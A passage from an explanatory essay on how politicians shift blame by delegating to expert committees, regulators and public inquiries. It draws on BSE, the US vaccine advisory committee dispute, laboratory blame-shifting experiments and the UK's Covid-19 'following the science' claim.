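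When a regulator calls its choice of assumption "science", politicians and campaigners find it harder to object. But a manufacturer that dislikes the result can call it bad science and demand a review by independent experts. The regulator may then reply that the choice was always a matter of policy, because it reflects how cautious the law requires regulators to be, and that outside scientists have no special authority over it.

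Jasanoff thought scientific advisory committees often worked best when scientists and officials could discuss facts and policy together, then agree on a boundary between the two that both groups would defend in public. Such an agreement can produce good decisions, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which judgements came from the scientists. The same difficulty arose again when UK ministers said they were "following the science" during Covid-19.

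### Mad cow disease

In November 1986, British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a disease that destroys the brains of cattle. It had spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. The urgent question was whether people could catch it from beef. A related disease of sheep, scrapie, had been around for more than two centuries without any sign of harming people who ate mutton.

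In February 1988 officials at the agriculture ministry proposed slaughtering sick cattle and compensating the farmers. The minister, John MacGregor, was unconvinced. Officials then consulted the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, who recommended asking a group of experts. The result was a four-man working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. Critics later pointed out that none of the four specialised in this family of diseases.

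The working party first met in June and immediately advised destroying the carcasses of sick cattle. Ministers introduced compulsory slaughter in August. This supports the innocent explanation quite well, since the advice led ministers to take an expensive measure they had hesitated to take. But waiting for the advice also meant that animals with visible symptoms could enter the food supply for several more months.

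The working party's February 1989 report concluded that cattle would probably not pass the disease on and that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". It added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". A small probability of a very large harm can justify a good deal of precaution, as the invented calculation above shows. Yet the report recommended little for human food beyond keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food, and it did not explain why organs too risky for babies were acceptable for everyone else.

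Southwood later explained part of this in an interview, saying that the group had considered a wider ban on cattle offal but thought the ministry would never agree to it. The scientists therefore left the option out because of a guess about politics, but readers took the report for a scientific assessment. In Jasanoff's terms, policy had crossed the line into science before any minister read the report.

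In June 1989 ministers went further than the Southwood report by announcing a ban on brain, spinal cord and some other offal in human food, which took effect that November. But they played down the ban's importance for health and continued to cite the report as evidence that the risk was remote. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the next agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

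On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that eating infected beef was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in the UK.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry into these events, which reported in October 2000. He found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed what they told the public. The campaign of reassurance was still a mistake, and when the truth came out, people felt betrayed. Phillips criticised departments for failing to examine the reasoning in the Southwood report, and for treating a provisional opinion as established science long after new evidence had weakened it. He recommended that officials check that they understand the reasons for expert advice and that those reasons appear sound. He also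 thought governments should not normally ask a scientific committee which policy to adopt if the choice depends on matters outside its expertise.

Others judged the government more harshly. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a comment in a medical journal, accused the government of "manipulating" the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, which advised it in the 1990s, and of wrongly pushing scientists into the limelight on policy. In a Commons debate in February 2001, a speaker said that ministers and officials had relied too heavily on such committees and that dissenting scientists "tended to be treated with derision" (Hansard, 2001).

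Over-reliance on a committee means letting it make choices that belong to ministers, whereas manipulation means seeking its endorsement for a choice already made. The record of 1988 and 1989 looks mostly like over-reliance. Ministers did not know whether beef was dangerous, asked people who might know, and then kept relying on the most reassuring sentence in the advice they received.

The report probably helped shield ministers from blame for several years, because it gave them an authoritative answer whenever somebody questioned the safety of beef. It protected them much less after March 1996. By then the Conservatives had spent seven years telling people that the experts considered the risk remote, and those reassurances became evidence against them.

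The main reform afterwards was procedural. At a Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) discussion, Phillips called for care in using expert committees, and participants welcomed the government's new guidelines and codes of practice for them. The meeting summary describes Southwood's group as having begun as an "informal working party". Formal rules can require a committee to state its uncertainties and explain its reasons, but they can do less to stop a minister from reading out only one line of the report or to ensure that someone can hold the advisers responsible.

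### Inquiries and the postponement of blame

The Phillips inquiry was itself an advisory body. The Labour government that appointed it had little to fear, because the inquiry was examining decisions made under the Conservatives. Ministers face a harder choice when an inquiry might criticise them.

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) lists the ways political scientists thought an inquiry might help such a minister. An inquiry takes the issue out of day-to-day politics and allows time for anger to fade or an election to pass. It may also block other investigations, such as one by a parliamentary committee. Appointing it suggests that the minister shares the public's concern and so cannot be one of the culprits. If the report is favourable, the minister benefits from the authority of the judge who wrote it. The legal scholar Gavin Drewry's idea that politicians harness the "myth"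 of judicial neutrality became known as the "borrowed authority" argument.

Ministers also have some control over public inquiries. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) reports that critics have complained for at least a century that ministers set the terms of reference, appoint the chair, control the resources and ignore the recommendations. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the law lets a minister dismiss the chair and withhold material from publication, but that no minister had used these powers to interfere.

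#### An experiment on borrowed authority

Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested two of these claims on 474 UK citizens in July 2004. All the participants read a news story about Nerpo, a fictional arthritis drug that the Department of Health had approved and later withdrawn. He based the story on Opren, a real drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths, and changed the details so that readers would not remember the outcome.

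In the first experiment, half of the 237 participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate every aspect of the affair. All participants then rated how responsible the minister was and whether he should resign, and the appointment made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.95). On a combined scale, participants held the drug safety agency most responsible, at 8.05, followed by the department at 7.11 and the minister at 6.05. Because most of the failure in the story was the agency's, this ordering is only weak evidence that an agency protects a minister.

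The second experiment had 240 participants in four groups. Each group read either a favourable or a critical assessment of the department, which came either from a judge's inquiry or from a politician. The favourable speech came from the minister and the critical one from the leader of the opposition, but the assessments themselves used the same words as the judge's. Participants rated how biased each was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed their answers to get a score for credibility:

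| Source | Assessment clears the department | Assessment criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry report | 4.13 | 6.22 |

The judge added 2.45 points to the credibility of criticism but only 0.28 to the credibility of a report that cleared the department. Sulitzeanu-Kenan called this "conditional credibility". People seem to have decided first whether a report matched their own view of the affair, and to have trusted the judge only if it did. Favourable assessments reduced the responsibility that participants assigned, from 7.69 to 6.97, but a judge's report did not reduce it significantly more than a politician's speech.

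These results should discourage ministers who hope to benefit from a judge's authority, but they have limits. The sample did not represent the British public. Participants also already thought the criticism more accurate than the defence, so another story might have produced different results. The first experiment compared a version that mentioned an appointment with one that did not mention an inquiry. It did not include a minister refusing victims' demands for an inquiry, which is often the real alternative.

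Sulitzeanu-Kenan found a similar pattern in a real case. In 2003 the judge Lord Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert involved in a row over the case for war in Iraq. Commentators praised Hutton's independence when they expected him to criticise Tony Blair's government. After he largely cleared it in January 2004, many of them called the report a whitewash, and voting intentions hardly changed.

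#### When ministers appoint inquiries

Another common claim is that ministers use inquiries to kick an issue "into the long grass", where people forget it. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) compared media coverage of 40 events in the UK between 1984 and 2003. Attention faded after an inquiry was announced, but it faded in the same way for events that had no inquiry. A minister who appoints an inquiry may therefore credit it with a decline that would have happened anyway.

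In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), Sulitzeanu-Kenan used a statistical model to study how UK governments decided whether to appoint inquiries after crises. Media attention, the government's popularity and short-term concerns about blame all influenced the decision. The effect of popularity suggests that ministers were not only trying to learn from failures.

There is reasonable evidence that blame affects the decision to hold an inquiry, but little evidence that holding one reduces blame. These findings are compatible, because ministers may overestimate the protection an inquiry gives them, or may appoint one because refusing would do them more political harm. The second explanation fits a July 2026 report, described in the Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*, which found that ministers often act only when it is politically expedient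 or "politically dangerous not to order an inquiry".

The public also has good reasons to want inquiries. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) notes that the inquiries into the Post Office and infected blood scandals followed several earlier investigations that failed to reach the root of the problem. In such cases ministers had avoided judgement for years before there was a public inquiry, and victims campaigned for one to end the delay.

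### The US vaccine committee since June 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or the health secretary, decides whether to adopt its advice. ACIP has more legal weight than most advisory bodies, because insurers generally have to pay for vaccines it recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendation. Its votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

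On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. Two days later he appointed eight new members, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Kennedy wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. Only replacing every member, he argued, would restore public trust. His department added that without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of members until 2028.

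Conflicts of interest would be a legitimate reason to replace advisers, and the committee once had a serious problem with them. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The department's point about 2028 is about who controls the majority, and would apply even if no member had a conflict.

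The new committee's main votes led quickly to official decisions:

| Vote | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: 5–1, one abstention | Use only flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal | Kennedy adopted it in July |
| September 2025: 8–3, one abstention | Give children under four separate measles and chickenpox vaccines, not the combined one | The CDC adopted it in October |
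| September 2025: unanimous | Leave Covid-19 vaccination to individual decisions | The CDC adopted it in October |
| December 2025: 8–3 | Stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby whose mother tests negative | The CDC adopted it later that month |

Susan Monarez, whom the administration dismissed as CDC director in August 2025, told senators that Kennedy had asked her to promise in advance to approve the committee's recommendations, whatever the evidence. Kennedy denied it. If her account is right, he asked her to decide before the committee voted, so its advice could not have informed her decision.

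In May 2025, Kennedy withdrew the recommendation of Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women without consulting the committee, whose members he had not yet replaced. In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children, again without a committee vote. President Trump had asked officials to compare the US schedule with those of other rich countries, and the department justified the change as bringing the US closer to them. The administration defended this choice largely as its own, which makes it easier to know whom to blame.

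Because Kennedy replaced the members so openly, their advice also protected him less. Southwood's report had reassured many people partly because they believed his committee was independent, whereas Kennedy's critics could point to the day he chose his advisers. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and several states began to follow medical societies or set up joint bodies.

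The Academy and other medical groups sued, arguing that the changes to the committee and the schedule violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked Kennedy's appointments, his appointees' votes and the new childhood schedule. One issue was a law requiring federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their members' views.

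The government appealed. In June the medical groups opposed its request for a faster hearing and accused the department of stalling for months (Law360, *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*). At the hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said the committee could not meet because the courts might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Zorn asked the judges to lift the order so that Kennedy could "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work". One judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

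The government has a serious argument that a court that decides who advises a minister also takes some control over decisions for which the minister has to answer. Kennedy was chosen by a president whom voters elected, unlike the 17 experts he dismissed. But Congress gave the committee's recommendations legal consequences for insurers and families, which it would have had little reason to do if it had regarded the members as the secretary's personal advisers. The balance requirement limits how far a secretary can shape the advice by picking the members, but the secretary can still reject their recommendations and explain why.

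## Experiments on whether delegation reduces blame

The cases of Ofqual, NICE and the vaccine committee cannot show how much blame politicians would have faced without these bodies. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos describes a comparison of two scenarios that would show this. In the first, the US Congress leaves the response to an emergency to the federal disaster agency, FEMA, which botches it. In the second, Congress runs the response itself and botches it equally badly. The comparison would test whether voters are more willing to support members of Congress in the first scenario than in the second.

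Because a real emergency cannot be repeated with a different body in charge, researchers randomly assign people to groups, present every group with the same bad outcome, and vary only who was in charge. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a large difference in blame is probably due to who was in charge.

### The delegation game

The economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran such a test with students in Zurich, who played a game in groups of four. They played for real money, at 3 Swiss francs a point (then about $2.40). The game works as follows:

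1. The group has 20 points. The first player can split them fairly, so that everyone gets 5, or unfairly, so that the first and second players get 9 each and two recipients get 1 each.
2. The first player can instead hand the choice to the second player, who cannot refuse to make it.
3. One recipient, selected at random, can pay 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the other players.

Before learning what the first two players had done, every recipient stated how many points they would take from each player in each possible case. The second player had no special knowledge and gained exactly as much from the unfair split as the first, so expertise and credible commitment can't explain why anyone would delegate.

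| What happened | Average points taken from first player | Average points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player splits fairly | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| First player splits unfairly | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegates, second splits fairly | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player delegates, second splits unfairly | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating reduced the first player's punishment for an unfair split by 69%, from 4.27 points to 1.31. The combined punishment of the first two players hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it), so the blame had moved from the first player to the second.

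Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, which left the first player with 7.69 points after punishment, and the fair split 60% of the time, which left 4.76. First players who delegated could therefore expect about 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 if they chose the unfair split themselves and 4.80 if they chose the fair one.

In another version, where recipients could not punish anyone, only 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when recipients could punish. Motives are hard to establish for real institutions, but here the researchers could test for one by removing the threat of punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people who delegated anyway may have wanted the money without having to think of themselves as greedy.

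The option to delegate did not make unfair splits more common. When recipients could punish, 39% of groups ended with an unfair split if the first player could delegate and 38% if the first player could not. But Bartling and Fischbacher cite work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber on other games, in which delegation led to more unfair outcomes. The suggested explanation is that the first player felt less responsible, while the delegate felt they were only carrying out orders.

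#### Dice, restricted choices and repetition

Bartling and Fischbacher then changed the game to test the limits of this protection. In one version the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40% of the time. When the die chose the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 from one who chose it personally. Delegating to the die protected the first player, but much less than delegating to a person did. If people treat an algorithm like a die, blaming a "mutant algorithm", as Boris Johnson did, was a weaker excuse than blaming Ofqual.

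In a second version, the first player could split the points fairly or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. This might have made first players who delegated look guiltier, since delegating was now the only way to get the unfair split. Recipients took slightly more points from first players than in the original game (1.53 instead of 1.31), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

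Other students played the original game ten times, in new groups each time. Recipients did not learn to punish the first player more for delegating, but first players delegated more as they gained experience, from 53% of the first five rounds to 66% of the last five.

#### Measuring responsibility

To explain these patterns, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's move raises the probability of the unfair split. Suppose recipients expect 10% of first players to choose the unfair split themselves and 50% to delegate, and expect delegates to choose it 40% of the time. Before anyone moves, its probability is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Delegating raises this to 0.4, and the delegate raises it to 1 by choosing the unfair split. The first player added 0.1 and the delegate 0.6, so the first player bears one seventh of the responsibility.

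This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment. A measure of how unkind each player's intentions were accounted for 29%, and the outcome alone for 21%.

The rules of the game may have exaggerated how much blame shifted. A recipient could take at most 7 points in total, so a point taken from the second player could not also be taken from the first. This limit mattered because 29 of 71 recipients took all 7 points from a first player who chose the unfair split personally. Citizens can blame a regulator heavily without blaming the minister any less.

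### Delegates without a real choice

The responsibility measure predicts that delegating to someone who is certain to do harm does not protect the first player from blame. Delegating already raises the probability of harm to 1, so the delegate cannot raise it further and the first player keeps all the responsibility.

Oexl and Grossman tested such a case in California with a similar game, in which the first player could divide $20 equally or choose between two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave the first and second players $9 each and differed only in which recipient got $2 and which got nothing. If the first player delegated, the second player could choose only between the unfair splits.

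Recipients still shifted some of the punishment to the second player when the first player delegated. The average amount they took from the first player fell from $2.58 to $1.92, while the amount they took from the second rose from $0.95 to $1.72. About the same proportion of recipients punished someone whether or not the first player delegated, so the change came mostly from how much they took.

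In another version, the second player only had to press a button, and the computer then picked one of the unfair splits at random. Recipients took hardly any more from the second player after delegation ($1.20) than without it ($1.06). They still seemed to take less from the first player after delegation ($1.64 instead of $2.17), although only 32 recipients took part and the statistical evidence for this drop is weaker. People may therefore blame a delegate only if the delegate makes some choice, even a trivial one.

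Not every selfish player delegated. Of the 40 first players in the main version, 15 delegated, 13 chose an unfair split themselves and 12 split the money equally. The researchers asked 12 of them how much punishment they expected. On average they predicted a loss of $3.04 for choosing an unfair split and $1.42 for delegating, so they knew that delegating would reduce their punishment. The two who chose an unfair split themselves expected a larger saving from delegation than the six who delegated did, although these groups are too small to show much.

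In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) argued that the sharing out of money in earlier games is far removed from politics, and that a recipient who takes points away may not think anyone has behaved wrongly. Hill instead asked about blame directly. Participants read short stories about a legislature and an administrative agency, then rated how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through the agency than when it produced the outcome directly, even if the agency had no power to change the result.

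Delegation may reduce blame even when voters see through it. Hill's participants could see that the agency had no real choice, but they still gave the legislature some credit for passing the decision on. If voters react the same way, Ofqual could have protected Gavin Williamson somewhat even if Roger Taylor was right that it had to follow the minister's policy. But in a real controversy, voters also hear the minister's opponents explain who gave the orders.

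### Potholes in Normaltown

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues studied blame for poor road maintenance in England. They asked 1,000 members of an online panel to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to fund street maintenance. Participants saw three photographs of badly damaged streets and rated the streets' quality at 8.57 out of 100 on average.

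The researchers then divided the participants at random into groups of 250. One group read nothing about who managed the service. The other groups read a statement, supposedly from the council's website, that named either the politicians, a unit inside the council or a private company as the day-to-day managers. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the politicians for several aspects of the service, including its standards, budget and results.

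| Who managed the service | Average blame of politicians | Difference from no information |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 75.44 | |
| Unit inside the council | 76.44 | +1.00, not significant |
| Private company | 77.90 | +2.46, not significant |
| Politicians | 80.60 | +5.16, significant |

Naming the politicians as managers raised the blame they received by 5.16 points (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 8.80). Naming the unit instead of the politicians reduced blame by 4.16 points (interval 0.53 to 7.80), but not below the level in the group that read nothing about management.

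Whether delegation reduces blame therefore depends on what citizens would otherwise have believed. A mayor who has promised to run the roads personally could avoid some blame by handing them to a manager before they deteriorate. But if nobody has noticed the mayor's part in road maintenance, announcing that a council unit is in charge gains the mayor nothing. James and colleagues suggest that simply raising the subject may make people think harder about who is at fault.

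All four averages are high. Even people who read that the unit managed the roads rated the politicians' blame at 76 out of 100 on average. The unit's effect was about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, and the different descriptions together explained only about 1% of the variation in blame. Most of the blame stayed with the politicians, though small effects can still matter in a close election.

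Part of the reason may be the kind of delegation. The politicians delegated only the management of the service and kept control of its budget, so participants could still reasonably blame them for funding. The unit was also part of the council, so the result does not show how much an independent body with its own legal powers would protect politicians.

#### Did blame return to the politicians?

Naming a private company reduced blame by 2.70 points compared with naming the politicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. James and colleagues saw partial "blame reversion", because citizens did not seem to accept a private firm's involvement as a reason to blame politicians less. They pointed to a survey in which 40% of people were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27% for charities and voluntary organisations. Perhaps citizens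 blamed politicians for choosing to use a contractor.

The evidence for this explanation is only weak. The effects of the company and the unit did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that one worked and the other failed. It was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. If a contract really reduces blame by 2.70 points, an experiment with the same precision would produce a significant result only about three times in ten.

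In *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting the service to a private company did reduce blame. The effects of delegation were usually weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, which the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

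The larger experiment makes it less likely that contracting generally shifts blame back to the politician. Attitudes to private companies may still matter for some places or services, but sample size could explain the earlier failure to find an effect at least as easily.

#### From blame to votes

*Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020) measured voting intentions as well as blame, because a politician who is blamed slightly less may not gain any votes. In online experiments, 1,105 US adults read about loans from the Small Business Administration or inspections by the Department of Agriculture. When they could tell that a programme had gone badly, they were generally less willing to vote for the incumbent politician. Identifying the administrator responsible tended to shift blame away from the politician and make participants more willing to vote for that politician.

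These results suggest that a named official may be especially useful to a politician. Large agencies divide work among many people, which makes it hard to know whom to blame. However, the US participants took an online survey in which they read about a failure and soon afterwards said how they would vote. In a real election they would also have weighed the economy, taxes and the rest of the incumbent's record.

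### Blaming others in public

Delegation can change how citizens divide blame even if the politician says nothing. If the politician publicly accuses the delegate, citizens can also judge how the politician behaves under pressure.

Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, used invented and real examples to compare elected executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis with those who shifted it to others. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support, apparently because people thought better of them as leaders.

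This is consistent with the experiments on delegation. The Normaltown participants learned who managed the roads from a neutral description, not from a politician making excuses, and they rated blame rather than general support. A politician could therefore get less blame for a failure and still lose support by complaining about the people who caused it. On this evidence, Williamson might have done better to leave people to judge Ofqual's role for themselves than to say on the radio that Ofqual "didn't deliver".

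The experiment compared accepting blame with shifting it, so we can't tell from it whether either is better than keeping quiet. Accepting responsibility in an experiment also has no later consequences for the executive. A real minister who says "this was my decision" may have to repeat it to an inquiry, and opponents can cite it when calling for a resignation.

Having someone else announce a decision can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the person dividing the money always made the decision, but a spokesperson sometimes announced it. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. The researchers attributed this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

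Their result fits blame reversion better than the Normaltown contracting result does. Adding a second person increased the decision-maker's punishment, whereas using a contractor in Normaltown did not detectably reduce blame. Unlike the delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the spokesperson had no decision to make. Someone who makes a decision but sends another person to defend it may look evasive.

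### Who the newspapers blamed

Experiments usually leave out the rivals, journalists and officials who argue about responsibility after a real failure. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) includes them by examining 424 statements from coverage of two European crises in seven newspapers, mostly German, French or Austrian. Each statement held a named government or delegate responsible for a contested policy.

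The researchers expected a delegate's independence to affect who was blamed. If a government controls a delegate, opponents can plausibly blame the government for what the delegate does. If the delegate is independent, even the government's opponents may have to criticize the delegate instead, or risk looking dishonest as people learn how the arrangement works.

The rescue of indebted eurozone countries provided a comparison. From May 2010, member states relied mainly on rescue funds that their governments controlled. In July 2012 the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and much of the task moved to the bank, which governments did not control. The researchers compared the 12 months after each change:

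| Target of blame | After May 2010 | After July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments | 69 of 112 statements (62%) | 30 of 89 statements (34%) |
| European Central Bank | 9 of 112 statements (8%) | 38 of 89 statements (43%) |

The total number of statements did not fall significantly, but the governments' share nearly halved. Government officials were among those who blamed the bank. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, reportedly warned that the bank's actions would endanger its independence. Some opposition politicians also criticised the bank when they might have been expected to attack the government.

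However, the bank had taken on a central role in the rescue by announcing a controversial programme to buy government bonds, so newspapers had good reason to criticise it more. The governments' smaller share of blame shows that delegation can protect politicians, but not that these governments escaped blame they deserved. They had at least tacitly accepted the bank's new role, but the newspaper counts do not measure how much blame they deserved for that.

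The other comparison concerned migrants crossing the Mediterranean, where the EU first relied on its border agency, Frontex, and later gave money, equipment and training to the Libyan coast guard. Blaming statements fell from 164 in the first period to 59 in the second. The governments' share fell from 38% to 31%, which was not a significant change.

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that an independent body attracts a larger share of the blame, while a foreign or private body makes the subject less visible to the domestic public. Newspapers still reported deaths and suffering at sea, but they more often described them as events in or near Libya, without holding a European government responsible.

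Both crises had eased by the second period, which could have affected the results. The researchers reply that easing pressure should have changed both cases in the same way, whereas total blame fell in one and the governments' share of blame fell in the other. This is reasonable, but the two crises may have eased in different ways. The sample also leaves out newspapers from Italy and Greece, where the policies had some of their greatest effects.

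The finding about independence means that a minister with the power to correct a regulator can also more plausibly be blamed for its mistakes. The health secretary accepted this risk by taking the power to direct NICE on its threshold.

### How much blame stays behind

All the studies found that delegation can reduce blame, but the size of the reduction varied greatly. One way to compare them is to divide the blame a person received after delegating by the blame the same person received for acting directly.

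| Study and delegate | Acted directly | Delegated | Blame remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher: player with a free choice | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 31% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher: die | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 64% |
| Oexl and Grossman: player with only unfair choices | $2.58 | $1.92 | 74% |
| James and colleagues: unit inside the council | 80.60 out of 100 | 76.44 out of 100 | 95% |

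The scales are too different for an exact comparison, since taking someone's money differs from moving a slider, but the gap between 31% and 95% is large enough to affect whether a politician should delegate. In the earlier example based on Fiorina's model, an unpopular policy brings 6 units of credit and 10 of blame. A politician who keeps 31% of the blame gains by delegating even if the delegate gets all the credit. One who keeps 95% sheds only half a unit of blame, and so gains only by keeping more than about 92% of the credit.

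A politician who expects delegation to work as it did in the laboratory could therefore be badly disappointed if it works as it did in Normaltown. The delegates in Zurich made a free choice and could have prevented the harm, while the council unit only managed a service that politicians still paid for. An independent regulator probably falls between the two, because it makes real decisions but within a law and a budget that politicians control.

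Another problem is that these experiments measured only short-term effects. The repeated game in Zurich lasted about 75 minutes, and the Normaltown participants gave their ratings immediately after reading who managed the roads. Neither experiment shows whether protection lasts until an election or survives a leaked letter. The reassurances about beef seemed to work for years before they backfired, so an experiment that ended in the first year would have made them look successful.

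Participants also received unusually clear information. James and colleagues admitted only people who had passed an attention test, then described the service to them. Many voters never learn who manages their roads, which could make real effects smaller. But a real minister can repeat the same defence for weeks, which the experiment did not test. The Normaltown figure could therefore be too high or too low, and applying it directly to a national scandal would be unwise.

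### The missing experiments on advice

Bartling and Fischbacher thought that shifting blame could be an important motive for hiring outside advisers as well as for delegating decisions. Their example was management consultants, who do not make decisions themselves but whose recommendations often lead to unpopular ones. But their game had no adviser, since the second player either received the whole decision or had no part in it.

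*Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments comparing US presidents who created a commission with presidents who acted directly. The experiments found no significant difference in approval, whether the commission helped to form the policy or to carry it out. Participants did not consider a commission's policies more effective either.

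These results should discourage presidents who hope that a panel of experts will make a policy popular. But the experiments measured approval of the president's action, not blame after a harmful result, so advice could still reduce blame. A commission that adds nothing to a president's popularity when it is announced might provide a useful excuse two years later. Reeves also suggests that presidents can use commissions to look active without suffering a backlash for inaction.

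Other experiments introduce experts only after the failure. In *When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party*, Lyons and Jaeger (2014) gave Americans expert testimony that blamed a particular party. People still blamed the party they opposed, even when the experts disagreed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiments on judges' inquiries likewise found that people did not simply accept an authority's account of who was at fault.

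Evidence about experts who assign blame after a failure cannot establish how voters judge a politician who consulted experts beforehand. Voters can take prior consultation as a sign of how carefully the politician made the decision, but to accept later testimony they may have to change their minds about a failure they have already judged. Someone might reject an expert's view of which party caused a disaster and still think better of a minister who had consulted experts before it.

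None of these experiments shows people the same failure and varies only whether the politician followed expert advice. Results on delegation are a poor substitute. Bartling and Fischbacher's responsibility measure gives a rather strange prediction if applied to advice. Suppose people think there is a 40% chance that a minister will approve a risky drug. A committee recommends approval, which raises the chance to 90%, and the minister then approves it. The committee has added 50 percentage points and the minister 10, so the committee would bear five-sixths of the responsibility for any harm, even though the minister could have rejected the drug.

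Many people would probably put more of the blame on the minister, because the power to refuse matters even if the minister rarely uses it. The spokesperson experiment gives this some support, since adding a person who had no decision to make increased the decision-maker's punishment. But unlike a spokesperson, who only delivers a choice, an adviser can give good reasons for it, and so might still protect the minister to some extent.

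A useful experiment would tell every participant that a drug had injured the same number of patients. One group would read that the minister had approved it without advice, another that experts had recommended approval, and a third that an independent regulator had made the decision. A fourth group would read that the minister had approved the drug against expert advice, which would help separate the protection gained by following advice from the extra blame for ignoring it. Some months later, the researchers could repeat the questions about blame after telling participants that the experts had expressed doubts which the minister left out.

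## The claim to be "following the science" during Covid-19

The UK government held 30 press conferences from 17 March to 17 April 2020, in the first weeks of Covid-19 restrictions. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of them, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on how the UK's four governments made their main decisions. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told the inquiry's chair, retired judge Heather Hallett, that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular choices. The pandemic left an unusually full record of what the advisers recommended and what ministers did, although it was not an experiment.

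### How advice reached ministers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together government and outside scientists during a crisis. It first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020 and held 105 meetings by February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Advice usually reached ministers in four steps:

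1. Specialist subgroups did the detailed work. One of them, for example, compared several universities' models of the epidemic.
2. SAGE discussed the results and agreed on a consensus view, while officials from government departments observed.
3. Vallance and Whitty turned this view into advice and presented it to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and other ministers.
4. Ministers weighed it against other advice, including the Treasury's on the economy, and decided.

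Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus system. He argued that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. But consensus made disagreement harder to see, and Hallett wants future minutes to state how confident the group is.

SAGE's members rarely learned what happened to their work. A co-chair of the behavioural science subgroup told the Inquiry that advice often seemed to disappear into a "black hole". Many of the scientists could not tell whether ministers who claimed to be following the science were doing so.

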